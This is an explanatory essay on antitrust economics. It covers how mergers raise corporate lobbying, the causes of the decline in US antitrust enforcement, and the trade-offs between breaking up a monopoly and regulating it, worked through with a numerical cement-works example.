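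In their model, customers will pay a price of *P* = *A* + *R* − *Q*. *Q* is the industry's total output, *A* reflects the size of the market, and *R* is the boost from a favorable rule, such as a tax on imports. Each unit costs 1 to make. The industry's total profit is then:

Two competing firms: 2(*A* + *R* − 1)² / 9

One merged firm: (*A* + *R* − 1)² / 4

The policymaker prefers *R* = 0, so the firms must offer *wR*²/2 in lobbying to compensate for a higher *R*, where *w* measures how much the policymaker minds the change. If *A* is 11 and *w* is 1, two competing firms get a rule worth *R* = 8 and spend 32 on lobbying. A merged firm gets *R* = 10 and spends 50. The increase comes from weaker competition and occurs even if the merged firm is no larger than the two firms were together.

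This result assumes that both firms want the same rule. If one firm had lobbied for the rule and the other against it, a merger would end their disagreement and might reduce lobbying.

The three economists followed companies that filed accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1999 and 2017. They counted merging firms' political spending together both before and after the merger, so that combining two budgets wouldn't look like an increase. After the average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent. The effect was stronger for large firms and for mergers within an industry. Industry trade associations also lobbied more. Campaign contributions rose only slightly, and the increase wasn't clear in every test.

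But mergers aren't random. New foreign competition, for instance, might push firms both to merge and to ask for protection. Cowgill and colleagues therefore also predicted each firm's mergers from merger waves in the industries where it earned its revenue, and found somewhat larger increases. They found little sign that firms had raised their lobbying in the six months before a merger, as they might have done to win approval for it. Still, a merger wave can coincide with a change in an industry's politics, and the economists call their own results "far from conclusive".

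### Does the spending change decisions?

A firm can spend more on lobbying and still lose, so *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry* (Moshary and Slattery, 2024) tracks both lobbying spending and which bills became law. It uses lobbying records from 27 states to compare the years before and after large mergers of car dealers. After the mergers, the industry's lobbying spending rose by 55 to 70 percent, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state, and bills that the dealers supported became 7.2 percentage points more likely to pass.

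They also found that lobbying didn't rise after mergers between dealers on opposite sides of a state border. These dealers lobbied different legislatures and had less to gain from coordinating. A general change in the car business would probably have affected both kinds of merger, so the difference makes a causal link more believable.

Moshary and Slattery estimate that the extra success was worth about $2.8 million to the industry in the following year. This figure is less certain than the change in lobbying because it depends on the assumption that dealers lobby to maximize their expected profits. The study also covers only one industry, in state legislatures that get much less public attention than Congress.

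The decline of US antitrust enforcement matters more, but its causes are harder to establish. The Justice Department brought at least 221 cases over monopolization, exclusionary practices and restrictions on distributors between 1955 and 1979, but only 22 between 1980 and 1997. In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (2022), Lancieri, Posner and Zingales found almost no evidence that voters had wanted the decline. The share of Americans who thought that many of the largest companies should be broken up rose from 38 percent in 1959 to 53 percent in 1981, and no winning presidential candidate ran on weaker enforcement.

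Most of the changes came instead through regulators, judges and obscure budget bills. In December 1980, Stigler and the law professor Richard Posner advised Ronald Reagan's transition team to weaken enforcement through appointments and smaller budgets, without going to Congress. It is unclear whether anyone acted on their memo, but enforcement weakened in much the way they proposed.

Lancieri and colleagues conclude that big business was probably responsible for the decline in antitrust enforcement. They argue that business promoted the ideas of the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who wanted narrower antitrust laws, and then benefited from higher profits. But a group can benefit from a decision that it did little to bring about. The law professor Eleanor Fox agrees that corporate money largely caused the decline, but gives ideas more weight than they do. By the 1970s, she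 writes, antitrust law had become so broad that it blocked even useful cooperation between small firms, while foreign competitors were overtaking American ones. She also doubts that the polls reveal much, because people who distrust large companies may want a new agency or limits on campaign spending and have no opinion on antitrust law.

Stronger evidence comes from a program that taught economics to federal judges from 1976, partly with corporate money. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after they attended, and found that the judges became more lenient in antitrust cases. Some may have found the economics convincing, but the companies that helped pay for the courses still got more favorable decisions.

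### Why small firms can win favors too

Olson's theory of collective action explains why concentration should help an industry organize. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to an industry and would take $1 million of lobbying to pass. If there are two equal firms, each gains $5 million, so either would pay the whole $1 million if it had to. If there are a thousand, each gains only $10,000 and would rather let the others pay. Customers have even less reason to organize. If five million of them lose $2 each, hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting the law.

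But large groups do sometimes organize. Olson argued that their associations attract members with benefits that outsiders can't get, such as insurance or technical advice, and use some of the dues to lobby. Large groups may also have enough members to influence elections.

American car dealers have been very successful at winning legal protection, although most dealer firms own only one or two dealerships. In many states, a manufacturer can't sell directly to the public or open a new dealership that would take too many sales from an existing one. Supporters of such laws argued that dealers' contracts couldn't protect them from manufacturers that undercut them, as Crane (2016) explains in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and Politics*. The dealers won much of this protection against some of the largest companies in the world, decades before their own industry began to consolidate in the 1980s.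 Dealers employ people and serve customers in almost every town, while car factories are in relatively few states.

So the mergers that Moshary and Slattery studied strengthened an already strong lobby. A breakup could weaken such a lobby but still leave it strong.

Comparisons across industries give the theory less support. A 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, cited by Cowgill and colleagues, found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. Researchers also disagree about whether concentration has risen. Zingales reported that more than 75 percent of US industries had become more concentrated over two decades. But Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that concentration fell between 1994 and 2019 in the typical narrowly defined product market. Both findings can be true, because a national company may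 enter many local markets and make each more competitive. The company's national size may matter more for lobbying in Washington.

According to an article in The Sling, lobbying records are a poor measure of political power because much corporate influence is diffuse and hard to see. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists several other channels, including charitable gifts, political connections, anonymous donations and the mobilization of employees. This is a fair reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a missing correlation. It doesn't show that the hidden influence is large, though, and a theory that treats both high and low spending as signs of power could not be tested.

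### Monopoly and fascism in Germany

The law professor Tim Wu, who supports strong antitrust laws, argued in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that concentrated industry helped bring Hitler to power and that the United States should take this as a warning. Germany had powerful cartels (groups of firms that agree on prices or output), and in 1925 its leading chemical companies merged to form IG Farben.

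The timing of corporate donations is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that big business brought Hitler to power. The historian Henry Ashby Turner found in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that large companies gave most of their political money to other parties before 1933. IG Farben made its best-known donation, 400,000 marks, after a meeting in February 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor. The money did help the Nazis in the election that March.

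In "Fascism and Monopoly" (2020), Daniel Crane examined IG Farben and concluded that extreme economic concentration helped Hitler consolidate power and prepare for war, though he accepted that big business had mostly not put Hitler in office. A government can control an industry more easily if it can deal with one company. In December 1933, for example, the regime guaranteed IG Farben a price for synthetic gasoline, which gave the company a secure profit and the regime a source of fuel for a future war.

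In this account, political power took control of economic power, nearly the reverse of how Zingales's circle begins. This suggests that a concentrated economy may be dangerous even if business owners have no political ambitions, because a dictator can take it over. But one country's history isn't enough to establish how much concentration mattered compared with the Depression, the lost war or the emergency powers in the Weimar constitution. Sweden also had large companies controlled by a few families, and it remained a democracy.

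### Which remedies would reach political influence?

A breakup may leave the owners as rich as before. When a company spins off a division, its shareholders usually receive shares in both parts, so they can still make the same political donations. But a breakup can change the reward for lobbying. If the new firms compete, more of the gain from any political favor will go to their customers, and the firms may want different rules from one another. The effect could be slow, because political operations tend to last. In the merger study, firms that had set up an in-house lobbying team went on to lobby in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Shareholders who own both firms might also prefer that they not compete hard.

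Limits on political spending are more direct. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, but in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled that companies may spend as much as they like on independent political advertising. The Constitution also protects the right to petition the government, so lobbying is hard to cap. Even a strict cap would not cover the job offers and connections that Zingales considers more effective. He therefore also recommends tighter rules on officials who move into business and more disclosure by companies.

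A wealth tax would fall on rich individuals, who Zingales thinks matter more than companies in financing campaigns. The rate would have to be high to limit their political spending much. If a $10 billion fortune earns 6 percent a year, a 2 percent tax takes $200 million, and the fortune still grows by $400 million. One year of that growth would cover what Elon Musk spent on the 2024 US elections, which was more than $250 million. A wealth tax also would not limit companies' lobbying budgets.

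Zoë Hitzig, Michelle Meagher, André Veiga and Glen Weyl propose "stakeholder remedies", which would give the people subject to a firm's market power a part in governing it, as summarized in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Remedies* (2020). The firm could keep the advantages of its size, and the government wouldn't have to regulate it in detail. In the imaginary railway example, the independent mines might get seats on the railway's board and could object if it tried to withhold wagons.

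Giving board seats to some of the people a company might harm would let them block its political plans, but much would depend on who got the seats. Workers already fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of Germany's largest companies, but they often share their employer's interest in tariffs or subsidies. Customers might oppose higher prices and still support a rule that shifts costs onto taxpayers. People outside the company would need some other protection.

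Each of these remedies also depends on the legislators and judges whom companies are trying to influence. Reform is still possible, since Congress passed the 1907 ban and the Clayton Act when the trusts were very powerful, but reformers may have to wait for a scandal or a crisis.

Carlton's objection that antitrust policy can't pursue every desirable goal applies especially to political power. As Chicago Booth notes, the United States already has campaign-finance laws, and it isn't obvious that antitrust officials should make up for those laws' failures. The courts have generally kept antitrust law separate from political activity. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers. In a VoxEU article, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti prefer to treat antitrust and political-spending rules as complements, and suggest that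 merger guidelines could consider lobbying power.

An official who can block a merger because of a company's political influence can also punish the company for supporting the opposition. Zingales himself warns that a government too strong for businesses to resist may seize their profits. A fixed limit on market share would leave less room for such abuse than case-by-case judgments about companies' politics. But it would also block some harmless mergers and do little to limit the political influence of thousands of well-organized car dealers.

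## When does splitting a firm help the economy, and when does it cost more than it gains?

Even without lobbying, a monopoly can harm the economy by selling less than it could to keep its price high. A breakup should bring the price down. But if one large plant costs less to run than two smaller ones, a breakup also raises costs, and the increase may outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

### A monopoly on an island

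Suppose a single cement works serves an island. To sell *Q* tons a week, it has to charge a price in dollars of:

*P* = 100 − *Q*

Each ton costs $20 to make, which economists call the marginal cost. The works also has a fixed cost of $500 a week, however much it makes. Its weekly profit is:

(100 − *Q*)*Q* − 20*Q* − 500 = 80*Q* − *Q*² − 500

To sell an extra ton, the owner has to cut the price of all the others, so the extra ton adds only about 80 − 2*Q* dollars to profit. This gain reaches zero at 40 tons, so the owner makes 40 tons, charges $60 and earns $1,100.

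Many customers would have paid more than $60. The difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay is the consumer surplus, which here equals *Q*²/2, or $800. Adding the owner's profit gives a total surplus of $1,900.

At a price of $20, customers would buy 80 tons and total surplus would be $2,700. The $800 difference is the deadweight loss of monopoly. It comes from customers who value cement at more than $20 a ton but less than $60, and so go without. The extra money the remaining customers pay isn't part of this loss, because it goes to the owner. But at $20 the works couldn't pay its fixed cost, so it would need a subsidy to stay open.

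### Natural monopoly

Economists define a natural monopoly with a formula. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing *Q*, then for every way of dividing *Q* into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

The economist William Baumol gave this definition of natural monopoly in 1977. Noam, who quotes it, notes that natural monopoly is closely related to economies of scale but not identical to them. If the cost per ton keeps falling as output grows, one firm will always be cheapest. But one firm may still be cheapest at outputs slightly above the level where its cost per ton starts to rise.

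The cement works is a natural monopoly because one firm can make *Q* tons for 500 + 20*Q*, while two firms would spend 1,000 + 20*Q*, however they divided the output.

Suppose a court splits the business into two equal firms, and each has to pay the fixed cost. Each firm chooses its output independently, taking the other's as given. The first firm earns most by producing:

*q*₁ = (80 − *q*₂) / 2

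The same is true of the second firm, so each makes 80/3, or 26.67 tons. The price falls to $46.67 and consumer surplus rises to $1,422. Each firm earns $211, which brings total surplus to $1,844. This is $56 less than under the monopoly, because the second firm adds a fixed cost of $500, while the extra cement is worth only $444 more than it costs to make.

A regulator could instead leave the works whole and set the price equal to its average cost:

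100 − *Q* = 20 + 500/*Q*

This gives an output of 73.17 tons and a price of $26.83. The owner breaks even, and total surplus is $2,677, only $23 below the maximum.

But regulators usually have to rely on the firm for information about its costs. If the owner convinces the regulator that each ton costs $40 to make, the regulator will solve:

100 − *Q* = 40 + 500/*Q*

The answer is 50 tons at a price of $50. The owner makes $1,000 a week while appearing to break even.

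| Arrangement | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated monopoly | $60.00 | $800 | $1,100 | $1,900 |
| Two equal firms | $46.67 | $1,422 | $422 | $1,844 |
| Regulator who knows the costs | $26.83 | $2,677 | $0 | $2,677 |
| Deceived regulator | $50.00 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $2,250 |

Customers would prefer the breakup to the deceived regulator, but total surplus is higher under the regulator. Antitrust lawyers disagree in a similar way about what "consumer welfare" means. *The (False?) Choice* (2013) explains that some use it to mean the welfare of everyone in society, including a firm's owners, while others mean only the welfare of buyers in the market concerned.

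The results also depend on how the two firms compete. If they undercut each other until the price approaches $20, neither can pay its fixed cost. One will eventually close, and the island will have a monopoly again. If they collude, they can return the price to $60 while still paying for two works, and total surplus falls to $1,400.

### What changes when fixed costs are smaller?

Splitting the monopoly in two increases total surplus if each firm's fixed cost is below $444. A smaller fixed cost also lets more firms operate without losing money. Four equal firms would make 16 tons each and charge $36, but each would lose money if its fixed cost were $500.

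| Fixed cost per firm | Total surplus: monopoly | Two firms | Four firms | Deceived regulator | Informed regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,900 | $1,844 | Not viable | $2,250 | $2,677 |
| $100 | $2,300 | $2,644 | $2,672 | $2,864 | $3,099 |
| $10 | $2,390 | $2,824 | $3,032 | $2,987 | $3,190 |

At a fixed cost of $10, splitting the firm into four leaves customers better off and produces more total surplus than the deceived regulator would. Splitting it in two works less well. At a fixed cost of $100, the deceived regulator would set a price of $41.72, so even customers would be better off under regulation than with two firms.

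The informed regulator always ranks first, partly because the example leaves out the cost of running a commission and assumes that a supervised owner has no reason to become wasteful.

The cement works also remains a natural monopoly in every row, since one firm always saves at least one fixed cost. That saving doesn't show that the island should have only one firm. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, makes this point about software. Writing a program costs a lot and supplying another copy costs almost nothing, so nearly all software meets the usual definition of natural monopoly. Yet video games compete fiercely because players want variety. (Tejas Narechania, a law professor, has argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies.)

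### Williamson's trade-off

In the 1960s the US Supreme Court refused to accept lower costs as a defense of a merger that reduced competition. Williamson (1968), in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, argued that this could be expensive. A merger that raises prices loses only the value of the sales that no longer take place, but a cost saving applies to every unit that the firm still sells. He concluded that a merger increases total surplus if:

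Δ*AC*/*AC* > (*k*/2) × *η* × (Δ*P*/*P*)²

The left side is the proportional fall in average cost, and Δ*P*/*P* is the proportional rise in price. The elasticity of demand, *η*, measures how strongly customers respond to price, and *k* is the ratio of price to average cost before the merger. If *k* and *η* are both 1, a cost saving of 2 percent offsets a 20 percent price increase. If *η* is 2, the saving has to be 4 percent.

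Williamson applied the same test to breakups. He argued that the benefit of a lower price has to exceed any loss of efficiency.

Williamson's formula overstates the gain from a merger when the firms were already charging more than their costs. If the two cement firms merged again, their average cost would fall from $38.75 to $32.50, saving $250 a week on 40 tons. The formula subtracts $89 for lost sales and gives a net gain of $161. The true gain is $56, because the firms would also lose the $7.92 they had been earning on each of the 13.33 tons they would no longer sell.

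He also noted that growing firms can often achieve the same savings without merging. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a merger whose savings are three times its deadweight loss is worth allowing only if the firms would otherwise need more than four years to achieve them. He acknowledged that the transfer from customers to owners is usually much larger than the deadweight loss, so even a slight concern about who gets the money can reverse the result. He thought Congress should judge the political dangers of great wealth separately.

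### Do mergers really save money?

In *The Horizontal Merger Efficiency Fallacy* (2024), Glick, Lozada and colleagues reject Williamson's approach altogether. They argue that a firm can cut its costs in ways that make society worse off, such as firing workers or polluting more, and that measures of surplus ignore how income is distributed. They also reviewed studies of actual mergers and concluded that the evidence of cost savings was "slim to none".

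A study of mergers between US electricity companies from 1994 to 2003 found that the buyers tended to be less efficient than the companies they bought, and that the acquired companies became less efficient after the sale. Another study, of US manufacturing, found that mergers usually increased market power but left the productivity of individual plants unchanged at best.

In their review, Glick and colleagues set a demanding standard for counting a merger's benefits. They didn't count the productivity gained when mergers of concrete companies put better managers in charge, because one firm could have hired the other's managers without merging. In practice, a badly run company may not recognize good managers or give them enough control.

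They also cite a study that found that marginal costs fell by 14 percent when the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American operations, while beer prices rose significantly. By Williamson's formula, with *k* equal to 1, a saving of that size in average cost would outweigh a price increase of up to 37 percent, even if *η* were 2. So total surplus may have risen although beer drinkers were worse off. Glick and colleagues reply that much of the saving was in transport, and that the brewers could have achieved it by licensing each other to make their beers.

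Merger studies are also an uncertain guide to breakups. Two firms may save little by merging, but after decades as one business they may share systems that would be expensive to duplicate.

### Two markups instead of one

A court could also split the cement business by stage, with one company making the cement and another selling it. If the seller pays a wholesale price of *w* and has no other costs, it will sell (100 − *w*)/2 tons. The maker earns most by setting *w* at $60, and the seller adds its own markup and charges $80. Customers buy only 20 tons. Total surplus falls from $1,900 to $900, and even the companies' combined profit falls from $1,100 to $700.

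If a breakup leaves two monopolies whose products are used together, each raises its price without considering the sales that the other will lose. Shelanski and Sidak (2001), in *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, cite the economist Jean Tirole's finding that, in simple models, removing the second markup always increases welfare. Their article was about the antitrust case against Microsoft, for which Sidak had worked as a consultant. When the government proposed separating Windows from Microsoft's applications in 2000, the economist Paul Krugman warned that the breakup might create two such monopolies, each adding its own markup.

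Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by contract. For example, if the maker sold cement at $20 a ton and charged the seller a flat weekly fee, the seller would choose a price of $60. Competition among many merchants also solves the problem, because if none can charge more than it pays for the cement, customers will again pay $60.

### Why an integrated firm might exclude its rivals

Chicago School economists used similar reasoning to argue that a monopolist has no incentive to take over the next stage of its industry. The cement works can earn the whole monopoly profit by charging competing merchants $60, so it would gain nothing by driving them out.

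But this argument fails if the monopolist can't charge as much as it would like. Suppose a commission holds the coal railway's freight rates down to cost. The railway then makes no profit from carrying its competitors' coal, but it can sell more of its own if theirs keeps arriving late. Economists call this foreclosure, which means shutting out rivals by using control of something they need. McNish describes a similar conflict in American telephone service, where local companies had to lease their lines to competitors and had a strong incentive to overcharge for them.

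A monopolist may also fear that a company in a related market will become a direct competitor. If enough people used a program that ran on any operating system, they would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft might therefore give up some revenue to weaken such a program.

Structural separation removes these motives, since a railway that owns no mines has no reason to care whose coal it carries. Separation is most attractive when one of the two stages is competitive, because customers then don't pay a second monopoly markup.

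### Networks that tip back

Some products become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. A messaging service with 100 users can connect 4,950 pairs of people. If a court splits it into two services of 50 users that can't exchange messages, the two together can connect only 2,450 pairs.

The two halves of a split firm may not stay equal. Once one has a few more users, new customers will prefer it, and each new customer makes it more attractive to the next. Customers of the smaller service then have a reason to switch too. Economists call this tipping. Shelanski and Sidak give the example of American local telephone service in the early twentieth century, which moved toward monopoly when AT&T refused to connect its network to those of independent competitors.

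Tipping is less likely if the networks can exchange calls or messages, which is called interoperability. Customers of rival mobile phone companies can call each other, so they don't need to join the largest one. Using several services at once, known as multi-homing, also reduces the risk. A driver can have both the Uber and Lyft apps open, and a passenger can check both. To make tipping less likely after splitting a messaging network, a court might also have to order the new firms to connect their services, and someone would have to supervise the connection.

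### Does competition encourage innovation?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which can destroy an established company rather than just reduce its profits. He called this creative destruction. Firms take the risk of innovating because they hope to dominate a market for a while, so high prices may help pay for progress. Shelanski and Sidak use the example of IBM, which the US government pursued in an antitrust case for 13 years. By the time the government dropped the case in 1982, the personal computer was overtaking IBM's mainframes.

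In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed why a monopolist may have less reason to innovate. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making cement from $20 to $10 a ton, and there are no fixed costs. The monopolist's profit rises from $1,600 to $2,025, a gain of $425. In a competitive market, the price is $20 and nobody earns a profit before the invention. An inventor with exclusive rights could then sell 80 tons at just under $20 and earn about $800. The monopolist gains less because the new profit partly replaces what it was already earning, and because it sells less cement.

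Arrow's result depends on the inventor having exclusive rights. If competitors could copy the process immediately, the inventor would earn nothing from it, and Schumpeter's argument would be stronger. Arrow also warned, in a 1995 declaration in an earlier Microsoft case quoted by Shelanski and Sidak, that penalizing success that did not come from anticompetitive practices would be like taxing technological improvement.

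Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built Schumpeter's idea into a theory of economic growth in 1992. In that theory, more competition reduced the reward for innovating and so slowed growth. In 2005 they and three colleagues added an effect closer to Arrow's. When two firms have equally good technology, fierce competition leaves both with low profits, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is far behind has less reason to catch up, because competition would take away most of its reward. In British patent data, they found that innovation was highest at an intermediate level of competition. A later study of American companies by Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relationship instead, so the best level of competition probably differs between industries.

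Splitting a firm into equal halves would at least give both new firms the same technology at the start. But they might duplicate each other's research, and each would have less revenue to pay for it.

Effects on innovation can easily outweigh effects on current prices. Williamson calculated that a merger cutting costs by 10 percent would at best break even if it slowed annual productivity growth from 3 to 2 percent, before counting any harm from higher prices.

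### Hovenkamp's case against breaking up platforms

In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), the law professor Hovenkamp argued that breaking up Amazon, Apple, Facebook or Google would usually harm consumers. He thought most digital platforms weren't natural monopolies, that competition was possible in most of their business, and that antitrust law could remove the practices that prevented it.

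Selling off a division may do little to increase competition. If a company makes 80 percent of the world's toasters and 75 percent of its blenders, separating the two businesses creates a dominant toaster company and a dominant blender company. To increase competition, a court would have to divide the production of each appliance, which may mean taking factories apart. Similarly, Amazon had about 67 percent of the ebook market. If it sold its ebook business to another company, the new owner would have the same dominant share, and customers would have to use a second website to compare formats.

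Hovenkamp preferred narrower court orders to breakups. Google paid Apple to make Google Search the default on iPhones, and a new owner of Google Search could keep paying. A court could ban the payments instead. He pointed to a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a college sports association's limit on televised football games. The association stayed intact, and the number of games on television rose from 89 a year to more than 200.

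For harder cases, Hovenkamp suggested making platforms share data or connect with competitors, or giving control of a platform to businesses that compete on it. In 1912 the Supreme Court let a group of companies, mostly railways, keep joint control of the rail crossings over the Mississippi at St. Louis, but required the group to admit other railways on fair terms. Joint owners may collude, however, and Hovenkamp cites associations of real-estate brokers that fixed their members' commissions.

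The appliance example works because toasters and blenders have little to do with each other. An app store and the apps it sells are much more closely connected, and separating them could remove a motive to shut out rival apps without creating a second app store. Hovenkamp's point that a sale leaves market shares unchanged doesn't refute that argument. He also conceded that a court ordering a company to deal with its rivals may have to set the terms and settle later disputes, which turns the court into a regulator. He accepted that the argument for a breakup is stronger in such cases.

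### Shelanski and Sidak's test

Shelanski and Sidak proposed that courts evaluate breakups and other antitrust remedies in three steps. A court would first compare the benefit of lower prices with any increase in production costs, assuming today's technology. It would then consider the likely effects on future innovation, discounted because they come later. Finally, it would subtract the costs of enforcement and choose the remedy with the highest net benefit, so it would prefer a remedy worth $8 that costs $1 to enforce over one worth $10 that costs $5.

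Splitting the cement works in two fails the first step if the fixed cost is $500, because it gains $444 and loses $500. If the fixed cost is $100, the split gains $344 overall, and the court can go on to consider innovation. If the split would not affect innovation, the court could compare it with a regulator. Even the deceived regulator would increase total surplus by $564, so the split would be better only if the commission cost at least $220 a week more to run.

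The test is useful because supporters of a remedy must say what they expect it to do. But Shelanski and Sidak would make the government prove that a breakup has a net benefit, even after a court has found that the company broke the law. Nobody can predict innovation well enough to prove much about it, so a company that had gained its monopoly illegally would often keep it. The test also measures total surplus, so a breakup that would make customers better off can still fail it.

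### Conditions that favor each course

A breakup makes the most sense when fixed costs are small relative to the size of the market, so that several successors can survive. Two may not be enough, because they may collude or still charge high prices. The split should also either create firms that sell competing products or remove a strong motive to shut rivals out of supplies or customers. Acquired businesses that still run separately are the best candidates. Hovenkamp cited Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2012 and 2014, although Facebook had begun to combine them with its own services.

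The case for regulation is stronger when duplication would be very expensive and customers all want much the same thing. McNish would regulate an asset as a natural monopoly only if it meets five conditions. It must have economies of scale that continue at every level of output, or network effects that interoperability and multi-homing don't cancel. It must also offer little variety and be separable from the competitive parts of the business. It must have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to rule out a temporary advantage, and regulating it must serve a compelling social purpose. The regulator also needs to know roughly what the service costs. In the cement example, with a fixed cost of $500, customers would be better off with two firms if the owner could persuade the regulator that each ton cost more than $37.29.

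Friedman's preference for waiting makes the most sense when a new technology is likely to end the monopoly soon. Hovenkamp writes that a monopoly lasting only a year probably doesn't justify a breakup, because antitrust cases are slow and expensive.

Many large companies combine a natural monopoly with businesses that could be competitive. McNish thinks that Google's index of the web may be a natural monopoly, since it is expensive to build and many websites block smaller companies from copying their pages. He doesn't think internet search is one, because companies can compete on how they rank and present results. A government could separate the index, regulate it and let competing search engines use it, provided the two parts still work well when separate. Making separate parts work together can be hard, as it is in electricity. Competing companies can run the power stations, but supply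 has to match demand at every instant and prices don't adjust that fast, so the American states that separated generation from the wires still needed a single operator to tell power stations when to run.

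## Can regulators control a powerful firm that stays whole?

Gas and electricity networks in the United States are usually local monopolies, and state commissions decide how much the privately owned ones may charge. A commission leaves the company whole and tries to keep its prices close to its costs. Under cost-of-service regulation, also called rate-of-return regulation, it works out how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

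*R* = *C* + *rK*

*C* is the company's operating cost, including wages, fuel, taxes and depreciation. *K* is the capital that investors have put in, and *r* is the return the commission permits on it. Suppose a commission supervises the coalfield's railway, which costs $60 million a year to run and has $400 million of capital. With a permitted return of 8 percent, the allowed revenue in millions of dollars is:

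60 + 0.08 × 400 = 92

If the railway carries 10 million tons a year, it may charge $9.20 a ton.

The commission can refuse to count wasteful spending, but it has to spot the waste first, and a company that expects to recover its costs has little reason to look for savings. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that if the permitted return is higher than the company's cost of capital, the company also profits from every extra dollar it invests. Say the railway can raise money at 6 percent, and a $10 million machine would save it $500,000 a year in wages. The machine isn't worth buying, because the money costs $600,000 a year. But the commission would let the railway collect another $800,000 a year as return on capital, so the owners would gain $200,000 a year while shippers, after the wage savings, paid $300,000 more.

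Early tests of this theory on American power companies gave conflicting results. Léon Courville found overinvestment in 1974, and William Boyes found none two years later. One reason may be that commissions reviewed prices only every few years, so a company could keep any savings it made in between. In 2015, Steve Cicala published better evidence from states that had stopped regulating power stations this way. After the change, their coal-burning plants paid about 12 percent less for coal than similar plants that stayed under regulation, and they chose less capital-intensive ways of cutting sulfur pollution. The price they paid for gas didn't fall. Gas trades on open markets, so regulators could already see whether a plant was overpaying.

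McNish would put some technology assets under utility commissions, but he accepts that the commissions won't find the price that perfect competition would produce. He calls trying to find it a "fool's errand" that took up too much of regulators' effort in the twentieth century.

### Capping the price

The British economist Stephen Littlechild proposed an alternative in 1983, when the government was preparing to sell British Telecom. The regulator would limit the company's prices and leave its profits alone:

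New price = old price × (1 + inflation − *X*)

*X* is a target for productivity growth, and British Telecom's was 3 percent at first. If the railway had the same target and inflation was 5 percent, its price could rise by 2 percent, from $9.20 to $9.38. If it cut its costs to $8.50 a ton, it would keep the 88-cent difference until the next review, and it would have no reason to buy the $10 million machine.

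The difficulty is choosing *X*. If the target is too easy, the company makes large profits at its customers' expense, and if it is too hard, the company may neglect its network. British Telecom kept beating its targets, and by 1993 the regulator had raised *X* to 7.5 percent. Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, set new limits for the regional power companies in 1994. A takeover battle that winter showed how much one of them could afford to promise its shareholders, and he tightened the limits within a year. Customers benefited, but the companies learned that a regulator might take their savings away early. A company under a price cap can also save money by letting its service get worse, so regulators usually have to set quality standards.

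### Paying for the truth about costs

Both methods need information that the company has and the regulator doesn't. David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out in 1982 what a regulator should do if it knows only which costs are possible and how likely each is.

Suppose the island's cement works might cost either $20 or $40 a ton to run, leaving aside its fixed cost. If the regulator sets the price at whatever cost the owner reports, an owner whose cost is $20 will report $40, sell 60 tons a week and make $1,200. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let a low-cost owner earn at least that much.

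The regulator can make lying less attractive by raising the price to $50 a ton for any owner who reports a cost of $40, and taking the extra $10 a ton as a fee. Customers then buy only 50 tons, so the lie is worth $1,000. This saves the regulator $200 whenever the works is cheap to run. But when the works really does cost $40 a ton to run, some customers go without cement that they value at more than its cost, a loss of $50.

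Baron and Myerson proved that the best policy generally has this form if the regulator cares more about customers' money than owners' profits. The lowest-cost firm prices at cost and keeps some profit as a reward for honesty, and any other firm charges more than its cost. So even an honest and skillful regulator can't avoid some loss. The regulator must also keep its promise not to use what it learns against the firm later, and Littlechild's second thoughts suggest how hard that can be. In 2004, Britain's energy regulator began using a simpler version that let network companies choose between a generous budget with a small share of any savings and a tight budget with a larger share.

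### How common is capture?

A regulator may also know the right price but set a different one. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler described regulation as something industries buy from politicians with votes and money. He argued that it is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can subsidize an industry, but an established firm may prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out, since newcomers would compete for any subsidy.

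Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, and railways wanted low ones. He found that states with more farm trucks allowed heavier loads. So did states where railways carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks did not yet compete seriously. These results show that organized interests influenced the rules, but they don't show an industry controlling its own regulator. A second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results.

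A better example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes from 1938 and over the next four decades let no new airline join the major carriers on the main routes. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, outside the board's control, and charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines for trips of similar length. But in 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control of fares, although most of the large airlines objected, which suggests that the industry did not fully control its regulator.

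Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often call an agency captured merely because a company liked its decision. They wanted anyone making the accusation to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it. They separated strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm. Abolishing the agency would make sense only when capture is strong. When it is weak, reformers could make capture harder, for example by paying consumer advocates to argue against insurance companies before the state regulator.

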